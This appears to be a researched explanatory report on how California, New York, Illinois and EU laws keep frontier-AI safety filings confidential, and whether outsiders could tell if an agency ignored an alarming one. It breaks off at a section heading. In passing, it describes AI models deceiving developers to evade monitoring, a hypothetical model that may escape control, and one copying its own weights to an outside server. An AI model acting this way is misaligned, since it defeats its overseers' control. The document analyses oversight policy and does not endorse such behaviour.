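# Confidential AI safety reports and whether outsiders can see a government ignore them

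## What do AI developers have to report to governments, and what would it mean to bury a report?

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report on the dangers of those models. The companies publish some of what they write and send the rest to a government agency, where the law keeps much of it confidential. Confidentiality is useful because an account of how a model went wrong could help an attacker or a competitor. But it also means that if officials received an alarming report and did nothing, outsiders might have no way to tell. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that an agency did this with an AI safety report.

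The state laws apply to a *frontier developer*, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Large frontier developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. Both figures come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which New York and Illinois drew on for their own laws.

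SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, after which he asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know about their systems and others check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma behind this approach: governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Developers' reports are supposed to supply the evidence for that decision, so an agency that shelves an alarming report defeats the purpose of collecting it.

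### Three kinds of document

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework describing how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, which results it would treat as dangerous and how it would respond. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Anyone can read these documents, but SB 53 lets the developer redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

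The company largely decides what its framework contains, including the thresholds for danger. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, but SB 53 sets no safety standard that every model has to meet. California may add such a standard. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported an order from the governor in September, and in November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

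Incident reports go to a government office, the *receiving agency*, after something has gone wrong. SB 53 counts four events as a *critical safety incident*:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
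- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone suffers harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's list was too narrow to cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. An incident report can be brief. It has to give the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

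An *internal-use assessment* covers catastrophic risk that could arise from models a developer runs inside the company, which may include models the public has never heard of. The developer sends the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of California's bill would have required public disclosure of these assessments. Amendments removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are both *safety filings*, meaning reports that a developer must send to government. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a single confidential portal for both.

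New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law, which WSGR Data Advisor compares with the other two, adds a yearly audit, starting in 2028, by an independent firm with access to unredacted material.

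| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving agency | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or as agreed |
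| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, for most provisions |

All three states also give a developer only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union also requires developers to report to its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

### Public-records laws, trade secrets and privilege

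A *public-records law* gives people a right to see documents that the government holds. In California, a person can request a record from an agency without giving a reason. The agency must look for the record, then either release it or name the legal exemption that allows it to refuse. Exemptions cover such things as police investigations and personal privacy. A requester who thinks the refusal was wrong can go to court, where a judge may read the document in private and decide whether the exemption applies. The state constitution protects this right of access, so SB 53 had to include formal findings to justify limiting it.

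California and New York exempt AI safety filings from public records law as a class. Some other exemptions require a judge to weigh the public's interest in seeing a document against the reasons for withholding it, but here a court would decide only whether the document was a safety filing. If it was, the exemption would apply however alarming the contents. An exemption usually removes an agency's duty to release a document without forbidding the agency to release it. Another law may forbid release, most likely trade secret law in this case.

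A *trade secret* is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method could qualify. The mere fact that a model misbehaved is less likely to qualify, because information does not have commercial value just because disclosing it would embarrass the company. A developer could still argue that details of the misbehavior would reveal how it builds or tests its models.

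An exemption lets an agency refuse a public request for a record, while a privilege lets someone refuse to produce evidence in a legal proceeding, as a client can refuse to reveal what they told their lawyer. California's records law doesn't change the rights of people in litigation. If Cal OES turned down a journalist's request for a safety filing, a party to a lawsuit in which the filing is relevant could still demand it, and the agency would need a privilege to refuse. California has one for information that officials acquire in confidence, but in most cases it is conditional, and the judge weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence.

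### A hypothetical filing

Suppose a large frontier developer is running a new, unreleased model internally. Its staff conclude that the model may evade the company's control, with a real chance of catastrophe if it does. The developer sends Cal OES a confidential summary of the assessment, as the law requires. An official reads it, but the agency asks the developer nothing, warns nobody and does nothing else.

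The case falls within SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and thereby contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The confidential summary may be the only warning anyone in government gets, because the other two kinds of document may be of little help. No transparency report is due, since the model is unreleased. There is also no critical safety incident to report, since the model has not yet hurt anyone or deceived its developer.

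A *buried report* is an alarming safety filing that the receiving agency reads and deliberately does not act on. If any part of that definition isn't met, the agency's silence has an innocent explanation.

The filing may not have been alarming. "May evade control" could describe a remote possibility that the developer has already guarded against, and an expert who reads the whole summary could reasonably decide to do nothing more. Outsiders who later saw only the worst sentence would overestimate the risk. The summary could also make a serious risk look minor, since the developer writes it and chooses the thresholds behind it.

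Perhaps nobody had time to deal with the hypothetical filing. LAist found that since 2017 California's emergency agency, Cal OES, had completed six of the more than 100 reports it owed on the lessons of past disasters, and that its account of the 2017 fire season was still unfinished in early 2026. That backlog has nothing to do with AI and isn't evidence of bad faith, but it makes simple neglect easy to believe. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but contains no such requirement for internal-use summaries, so an official could leave the filing unopened without breaching an express duty.

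The agency may also have acted quietly. An official might have called the developer, learned that it had shut the model down, and closed the matter. If the filing is confidential, the follow-up may well be too, and the public would see nothing, just as if the agency had really buried the report.

*Collusion* is a spoken or tacit understanding by which officials and a developer both gain from leaving a report buried. It does not require a bribe. A report can also be buried without collusion. For example, an official might shelve a warning to hide their own earlier lapse, without the developer's knowledge. To prove collusion, an investigator would have to show that the report was alarming and that the agency chose to ignore it. They would also have to show what each side stood to gain and that each relied on the other's silence.

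### Deep and shallow secrets

Whether anyone would start such an investigation depends on what outsiders already know. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished deep from shallow secrets, mainly in private dealings such as contracts, and *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) adapted the idea to governments. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and have some idea what it is, so they can ask questions or sue. With a *deep secret*, a small group of officials in similar positions conceals the existence of the information, and outsiders cannot check how the group uses it because they do not know it exists.

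Most government secrets fall somewhere between the two. Pozen measures depth by how many people know that a secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. For example, if a few Justice Department lawyers hear of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader, the secret becomes shallower even if the public still knows nothing, because the lawyers have a different job and may object. The hypothetical filing would be closer to a deep secret. SB 53 requires Cal OES to limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, so few people would read the filing, and they would probably be similar sorts of people. Because timing also matters, Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret if the public learned of it just after the killing, and news of the filing would come similarly late if it broke after the model had escaped.

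Pozen argues that public rules about secrecy, by contrast, make secrets shallower, but only to the extent that they give people notice of what officials might be hiding. He illustrates the limit with the atomic bomb. Americans in the Second World War expected their government to develop weapons in secret, but hardly any of them could have expected a nuclear one, so the depth of the secret depends on whether one means that weapons were being developed or that one of them was nuclear. Anyone can read SB 53 and learn that large frontier developers send Cal OES confidential risk summaries, usually four times a year. The existence of the hypothetical filing is therefore a shallow secret, but the warning inside it, and the decision to ignore that warning, could be a deep one.

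## What do California and New York keep secret?

California's SB 53 lets developers remove passages from the documents they publish and lets Cal OES refuse to release the filings it receives. New York and Illinois copied most of these rules, but they changed details that affect how easily an outsider could notice that the government had ignored a report.

### Redactions in published documents

California lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, such as one on classified information. The developer decides when a redaction is justified, even when the reason is public safety or national security rather than its own interests. The law does not require any official to approve the redactions, and it does not give Cal OES a right to read the full text. The developer may discard that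 text after five years.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer whose published documents do not comply with SB 53, so redacting without a valid reason carries some risk. But the Attorney General would first need grounds for suspicion, and the only clue may be the developer's own note about what it removed. That note can be vague, because the developer has to explain the redaction only as far as the reason for it allows. If a company removed a paragraph about how its model had helped testers plan a biological attack, for example, it could write "details of a hazardous capability, removed for public safety." Readers would learn only that the paragraph existed and roughly what it concerned, but they could then ask about it.

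A developer can also leave information out without redacting it. The transparency report only has to summarize the developer's risk assessments. Any summary omits most of the original, and the developer doesn't have to mark or justify the omissions. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called a model safe and left out a failed test would probably break that rule, but one that covered the failed test in a single bland sentence might not.

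### What Cal OES receives

Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but only large ones have to send internal-use summaries. SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53.

An incident report may never contain more than the short description the developer sends within the first 15 days. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand an amendment. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES doesn't have to review their reports.

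SB 53 sets even fewer requirements for internal-use summaries, and doesn't specify their length or contents. The developer has to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so if it made no assessment in a given quarter, it has nothing to send. It must publish a framework describing how it assesses these risks, and must follow it. But the developer writes that framework, so the number and depth of the assessments depend largely on what it chose to promise. The ban on misleading statements isn't limited to public ones, and appears to cover these summaries too.

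The rule limiting access to staff with a specific need to know applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models," which seems to cover more than the quarterly summaries. An incident report has to state whether the incident involved internal use, and if it did, the same restriction probably applies. SB 53 doesn't define a need to know, so Cal OES decides who has one. It could give access to every specialist on its staff who might understand the risk, but if it wanted to suppress a report, it could give access to only two people, and it would be hard to show that it had broken the rule.

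### What the public-records exemption covers

Section 22757.13(f) of California's Business and Professions Code exempts three kinds of document from the Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, reports of internal-use assessments, and reports from employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. The exemption probably also covers incident reports from members of the public, because those reports go through the same Cal OES system. People who file one can still publish what they wrote. The exemption has no end date, so a report remains exempt even after the danger has passed and the developer has retired the model.

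An exemption does not itself forbid release, so Cal OES may publish most incident reports if trade secret and other laws permit it. It may not publish internal-use summaries, because that would break the need-to-know rule. An official who thought the public should see the hypothetical filing could not lawfully post it online.

In findings required by the state constitution, the California Legislature said that publishing these reports could endanger people or "compromise the response to an incident." That is a convincing reason to withhold a report about a model that is still loose on the internet, since an attacker could use the details, but a weaker reason to withhold a year-old summary about a model the developer has since shut down. The Legislature's explanation doesn't include trade secrets, which developers can cite when they redact published documents.

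### Records of what the agency did

SB 53's exemption covers the reports but not the agency's records of how it handled them. Those records might include a log of filings, an analyst's notes, emails to the developer and a memo closing the file. They could show whether the agency responded to a report, which the report alone could not. SB 53 does not mention them, so the general exemptions in California's Public Records Act apply.

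Cal OES has an unusually broad public records exemption. Section 7923.600 of the Government Code exempts records of investigations by the Attorney General, the police and, by name, the Office of Emergency Services. It also exempts complaints to those bodies, along with their intelligence information and security procedures. However, in *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001), the California Supreme Court interpreted "investigations" to mean inquiries into whether someone has broken the law or may do so. SB 53 sets no general safety standard, so a model can be alarming even if its developer hasn't broken the law. If Cal OES did nothing about a report, it would have no investigation records to withhold. If it questioned a developer only to understand a danger, it might have trouble calling the exchange an investigation, but it could argue that the answers were intelligence information.

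Cal OES could also invoke a provision of the Public Records Act that lets an agency withhold any record if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A similar test applies to drafts, notes and internal memos that the agency does not normally keep. In *Times Mirror Co. v. Superior Court* (1991), the California Supreme Court used the general test to let Governor George Deukmejian withhold five years of his appointment calendars from the *Los Angeles Times* because they would have revealed how he made decisions. The court accepted that a more specific request might succeed. A request for Cal OES's letters to one developer about one filing would be far more specific, and a judge might well give weight to the public's interest in knowing whether the agency had responded to a warning.

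The outcome would probably depend on the type of record. The date on which Cal OES received a summary doesn't reveal official advice or technology, so the agency would struggle to justify withholding it. It could more easily withhold an analyst's candid opinion of the summary. A letter asking the developer for more information might contain trade secrets or quote the exempt filing, but if the agency could reasonably separate those passages, it would have to remove them and release the rest.

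The Public Records Act gives access to existing records, and an agency generally does not have to create a new one to answer a question. If an official read the hypothetical filing and wrote nothing down, the only record might be the filing itself. *Haynie* also established that an agency need not list the records it is withholding, so a requester might not be able to tell whether a refusal covered many records or a single email. The most revealing answer might be that Cal OES had no correspondence with the developer, which would suggest that nobody had followed up in writing, although someone might have telephoned.

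### How internal-use assessments became confidential

The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers. SB 53 began more modestly, with a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced amendments that would require the largest companies to disclose safety information publicly (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

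That version would have required a large developer to post its internal-use assessments on its website, on a schedule it had set in advance, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing. The developer could have redacted the assessments on the same grounds as its other publications, as long as it described what it had removed and why. Incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General instead of Cal OES.

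By September 5 the bill required only a confidential summary. In a second analysis, dated September 11, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." Legislators had also dropped yearly independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee warned that the changes came so late that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

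*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others opposed it unless legislators amended it. One frontier developer, Anthropic, supported it. The committee's list doesn't link specific changes to specific opponents, so it doesn't show who asked for the internal-use assessments to become confidential, or why.

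The amendment replaced an assessment for the public with a summary for the state. Under the July text, the developer in the hypothetical case would have had to post its assessment that the model might escape. Even if the company had redacted nearly all of it, readers would have known that the assessment existed, when it was posted and what sort of material was missing, and they could have asked officials what they were doing about it. The July text also weakens the Legislature's public-safety reason for full confidentiality, because it already let developers redact passages that endangered public safety.

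Legislators also shortened the list of incidents that developers have to report. The July version of the bill included the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any deception a model used to get around its developer's controls outside a test, even if it didn't raise the risk of catastrophe. The final law doesn't require a report in those cases, and an unreported incident is harder to discover than a confidential filing.

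The safety rules Newsom ordered in September 2026 revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters. But he cannot change SB 53's confidentiality rules by executive order; that would take another act of the Legislature.

### When a federal standard replaces a state filing

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require any report to California.

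Cal OES first adopts a regulation designating the federal standard. A developer can then declare that it will follow that standard, and it counts as complying with California's incident-reporting rules for as long as it does. Breaking the federal standard violates SB 53, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on any developer that chose to rely on it.

The purpose is presumably to spare developers from reporting the same incident twice. But a developer might then report a serious incident only to a federal agency, under federal secrecy rules, and Cal OES would have no report for a California legislator or court to request. The state could still penalize the developer if it learned that the developer had broken the federal standard.

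Outsiders would at least know about the change in advance, because Cal OES would have to adopt a public regulation. SB 53 doesn't exempt the developer's declaration from the Public Records Act, so people could probably obtain that too. A developer that followed a federal standard for incidents would still have to send Cal OES its regular internal-use summaries, because that duty is in a different section of the law.

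Congress may eventually pass a law that Cal OES could designate as a suitable standard. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) explains that a draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would write the approach of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Congress could also override the state rules entirely, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

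### Federal activity and federal contracts

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government," so developers do not have to cover those risks in their frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries. If the military lawfully used a frontier model in a way that might kill thousands of people, SB 53 would not require the developer to warn California.

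The exclusion affects incident reports less. A developer does not have to report harm from an excluded risk as harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model counts as an incident only if it shows a greater catastrophic risk of the kind the law covers. But a loss of control that causes death or injury is a critical safety incident even if it falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. So is the theft or alteration of a model's weights if a person is hurt as a result. If a federal agency lost control of a model and someone died, the developer would still have to tell Cal OES, unless another part of the law excused it.

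It's also unclear how far "activity of the federal government" extends. A soldier using a model is an easy case, but a company testing a model in its own offices under a military contract is harder, because the company does the work and the government pays for it. The law has no procedure for deciding whether the activity is lawful, so the developer would have to make the first judgment itself.

Under a separate clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. If a contract barred the developer from telling anyone about a project, that term might cancel its duty to report the project's dangers to California. A court might interpret "strictly" narrowly and require the developer to report whatever the contract did not clearly forbid. But the developer does not have to tell the state that it is relying on this clause, so the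 question might never reach a court.

If a federal agency and a developer wanted to keep a danger secret, the contract clause could help them more than the public-records exemption. Cal OES would never receive a filing, so they wouldn't need anyone there to ignore it.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Those changes became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The new version has the same grounds for redaction, the same five-year retention period and the same exclusion for lawful federal activity, but it does not have California's clause on federal contracts.

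Large frontier developers will fund New York's new office that receives their filings. Each must give the office a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, that identifies its main owners and the people who will answer the state's questions. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed one. New Yorkers will therefore know which developers owe the state internal-use summaries, even though they can't read the summaries. SB 53 does not require California to publish such a list.

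New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day deadline starts with "discovering" the incident. A company that wanted more time in California could argue that it had not discovered an incident until it finished its internal investigation. That argument would be harder to make in New York.

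The New York State Senate's text exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law. The exemption covers internal-use reports "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one," but the duty to send them is in section 1422, which seems to be a drafting error. California's law puts the equivalent duty in the section on published documents. New York's drafters moved it to the section on reporting and apparently forgot to update the reference.

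Someone seeking an internal-use summary could argue that the exemption does not apply to it. The office could reasonably reply that Section 1421 requires developers to explain how they assess internal-use risks, so the assessments themselves might be "pursuant to" that section. The act also requires the office to let developers submit the summaries confidentially and to limit access to authorized staff. A judge would probably conclude that the legislature meant to exempt the summaries. If not, the office could still rely on the general exemptions, including the one for trade secrets, but it would have to justify withholding each part of the summary.

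New York's law is also somewhat clearer about an agency's own records. The Freedom of Information Law generally exempts internal communications, but not statistics, factual data or final decisions. A requester should be able to learn how many summaries the office received, and perhaps obtain a formal decision to take no action. If the office didn't act on a filing but never formally decided not to, there might be no decision to request.

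The RAISE Act allows the office to consider new reporting and publication requirements, including for information after an incident. The office could, for example, make developers publish a short account of each incident once the danger was over. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power. The only regulations it expressly lets Cal OES adopt are those designating federal standards.

New York also requires a developer that follows a federal standard to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. The public still could not read the copy, but the state would know about a warning even if a federal agency ignored it.

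### What Illinois added

Illinois is the only US jurisdiction that requires independent safety audits, according to Dunne. John Bailey compared the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The audits address a weakness in that approach, since the published documents are mostly developers' descriptions of themselves.

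Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor will check whether a large developer has met its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The developer may require the auditor to read unredacted material on its premises and restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

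An auditor outside both the company and the government should therefore know whether the developer sent its internal-use summaries. The auditor won't check whether the state read them, because the audit covers only the developer. The state is entitled only to the redacted version of the audit report, so a private auditor may know more about a developer's failings than the agency that oversees it.

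In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General must both review incident reports, so both offices would have to fail to act for a report to be ignored. Only the emergency management agency receives the internal-use summary.

Illinois's public-records exemption is wider than those in the other states. It covers incident reports, internal-use reports and employee reports, as well as any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that reach the state. The General Assembly made a cross-reference mistake of its own by exempting employee reports "made under Section 30" when the provisions on employee reports are in Section 20.

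Illinois also lets a federal standard replace more of its law. A developer that follows a suitable standard can satisfy the whole act, potentially including the duty to send internal-use summaries, and does not have to send Illinois copies of its federal reports. But the conditions are harder to meet, because the federal standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

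| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents exempt from public-records law | Incident, internal-use and employee reports | Incident and internal-use reports, the latter with a faulty cross-reference | Incident, internal-use and employee reports; unredacted audit reports; auditors' papers |
| Who in government may read internal-use reports | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorized to know | Staff with a specific need to know |
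| Outside access to text the developer redacted | None required | None required | Independent auditor, from 2028 |
| Public list of large developers | Not required | Required | Required |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting, with no copy to the state | Incident reporting, with a copy to the state | Potentially the whole act, if the standard requires audits |
| Exception for conflicting federal contracts | Yes | No | No |

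## What does the European Union keep secret?

The European Union's AI Act requires officials to keep certain kinds of information confidential, but unlike the laws in California and New York, it doesn't exempt safety filings from public-records law. Requests for documents fall under a general access law from 2001. This should give outsiders a better chance of seeing a filing than they have in those states, because an official may have to read the document and justify withholding each part of it. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, often withholds whole files without examining each document.

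### What developers send to the AI Office

The act's strictest rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk," meaning versatile models powerful enough to do serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate.

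The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey Article 55, but it can choose another way to show that it does. Signatories promise the AI Office three kinds of document:

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
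| Framework for assessing and limiting risk | Within five business days of the developer confirming it | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report on one model's risks and safeguards | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious-incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |

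The AI Office gets the frameworks and model reports in full, except for anything that national security law obliges the developer to remove from a model report. Cal OES has no right to read what a developer has redacted. The public summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the model's safeguards. A developer can also skip the summary of a model report if the model is similar to one it has already assessed and at least as safe.

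act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, sets out the deadlines for incident reports. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days after that. An official who wanted to bury the first report would therefore have to keep ignoring new ones.

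The first report must also include any action the developer recommends that the AI Office take. If the AI Office ignored the report, its file might contain the advice it did not follow.

However, the hypothetical filing in California might never exist in Europe. The developer was running the model only inside the company, and a model report isn't due until a model goes on the market. According to the act's preamble, the rules for models should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Nothing had gone wrong yet, so there was also no incident to report. The EU has no equivalent of California's quarterly summaries, and the AI Office might not know about the danger.

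A European example therefore has to involve an incident. Suppose a model already on the market copies its own weights to a server outside the company. The Code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach even if it hurts nobody, so the developer has five days to report it. The developer recommends that the AI Office warn companies that rent out computing power, since the model might try to run on their machines. An official reads the report and deliberately does nothing. An employee who then used the AI Office's whistleblower tool would be warning the same agency.

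### Article 78

Article 55 makes everything the AI Office obtains under it subject to the EU AI Act's *Article 78*, which deals with confidentiality. Article 78 binds the Commission, national regulators, the bodies that certify AI products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the act. That would include an outside expert whom the AI Office had hired to test a model. All of them must protect five interests in particular:

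- intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code;
- effective enforcement of the act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Article 78's list of protected interests doesn't include an agency's wish to avoid embarrassment. But the list is open-ended, and the interest in effective enforcement is broad enough that an official could argue that releasing almost any incident report would make developers less open in the next investigation. The protection of trade secrets has an exception, taken from a 2016 EU directive, for people who reveal them while exercising their freedom of expression or to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

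Article 78 does not affect officials' rights or duties to exchange information with each other and issue warnings, or anyone's duty to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission and national governments may also send confidential information to regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. So Article 78 would not stop the AI Office from warning computing companies about the escaped model.

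Authorities must delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it. This limits what hackers could steal from a regulator that holds many developers' secrets, but it could also help an agency hide that it had ignored a warning. If the AI Office decided it no longer needed the report on the escaped model, it might delete the evidence that anyone had warned it. The developer would still have a copy, because the Code requires signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years.

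Article 78 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2025. Some online copies give the act's general start date, August 2, 2026, but Article 113 makes Article 78 apply a year earlier. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* also gives the 2025 date, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed other parts of the act, did not change it. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. If the AI Office took no visible action on a report before then, it may have been because it had little power to act.

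### The right to request documents

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to see documents the Commission holds, including those that companies sent it. Requesters don't have to give a reason. If the Commission refuses, they can ask it to reconsider, and after that they can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration.

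The regulation's exceptions differ in strength. The Commission must withhold any document whose release would undermine public security, however much the public might gain from seeing it. It must also withhold documents whose release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure," in which case it must release them. The same rule applies to internal documents whose release would seriously undermine the Commission's decision-making. If an exception covers only part of a document, the requester should get the rest.

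The public-security exception could justify withholding an explanation of how the model in the example copied its weights. It would be harder to justify withholding the report's date or the developer's recommendation on that ground. The developer might say that releasing these passages would damage its commercial interests, and the requester would then have to rely on the public-interest override. Another EU law presumes that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighs commercial interests, but no such presumption exists for AI safety.

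Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist, tested the override in a case about AI. He requested documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on border control technology that included software meant to detect lies from travelers' faces. The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the funding, released some and withheld others to protect the commercial interests of the companies and institutes involved. In 2021 the General Court ruled that the agency had withheld too much and had failed to decide on part of the request. But the court did not accept that the public interest justified releasing the commercially sensitive parts, reasoning that the public could learn about the project from the results its members had to publish.

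Breyer appealed, arguing that the public needed to debate such technology while researchers were still developing it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected his appeal on September 7, 2023, as DeBandt's *Breyer Case* describes. The Commission could make a similar argument for withholding model reports, since the Code promises the public a summary of many of them. The argument would be weaker for the report on the escaped model, because nobody has promised to publish anything about that.

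The override has succeeded against commercial interests at least once. Two nonprofit groups asked the Commission for technical standards on toy safety, which a private standards body sells. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024) summarizes the dispute, and Agence Europe's *European harmonised technical standards on toy safety must be accessible to public* reports that the groups won in March 2024. The Court of Justice reasoned that these standards are part of EU law and that people should be able to read the law. A developer's incident report isn't law, so someone asking for it would need a different argument, presumably about safety.

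### Refusing whole files

The Commission is supposed to examine each document before refusing to release it, but the EU's courts let it presume, without looking, that releasing certain kinds of document would do harm. These *general presumptions* cover the Commission's files on mergers, state subsidies, ongoing fraud investigations and some other subjects. A requester can try to show that a presumption doesn't apply to a particular document, or that an overriding public interest favors release, but either is difficult without having read the document. The blog EU Law Analysis (2025) objects that presumptions allow the Commission to "leave a large part of its key activities outside public access."

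In December 2024 the Commission wrote a list of presumptions into its rules. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* points out that the list includes proceedings under two recent laws on large technology companies, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, although the Court of Justice had not established presumptions for either.

The Court of Justice ruled in two cases on January 22, 2020, that an agency may examine a document individually even where it could presume that the document is confidential. The European Medicines Agency had agreed to release, with some passages removed, a clinical study of PTC Therapeutics' drug for muscular dystrophy and toxicology studies of MSD's flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both companies sued, arguing that the agency should have presumed that the studies were confidential. The court ruled against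 them. It also said that a company opposing release must explain how specific passages would harm it, and that the harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical.

In both medicines cases, the agency wanted to be open. The cases suggest that the AI Office could publish much of an incident report over the developer's objections, as long as it protected genuine trade secrets. They help less when the agency wants to keep the report secret, because the agency decides whether to use the presumption.

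### The journalist who asked for X's risk report

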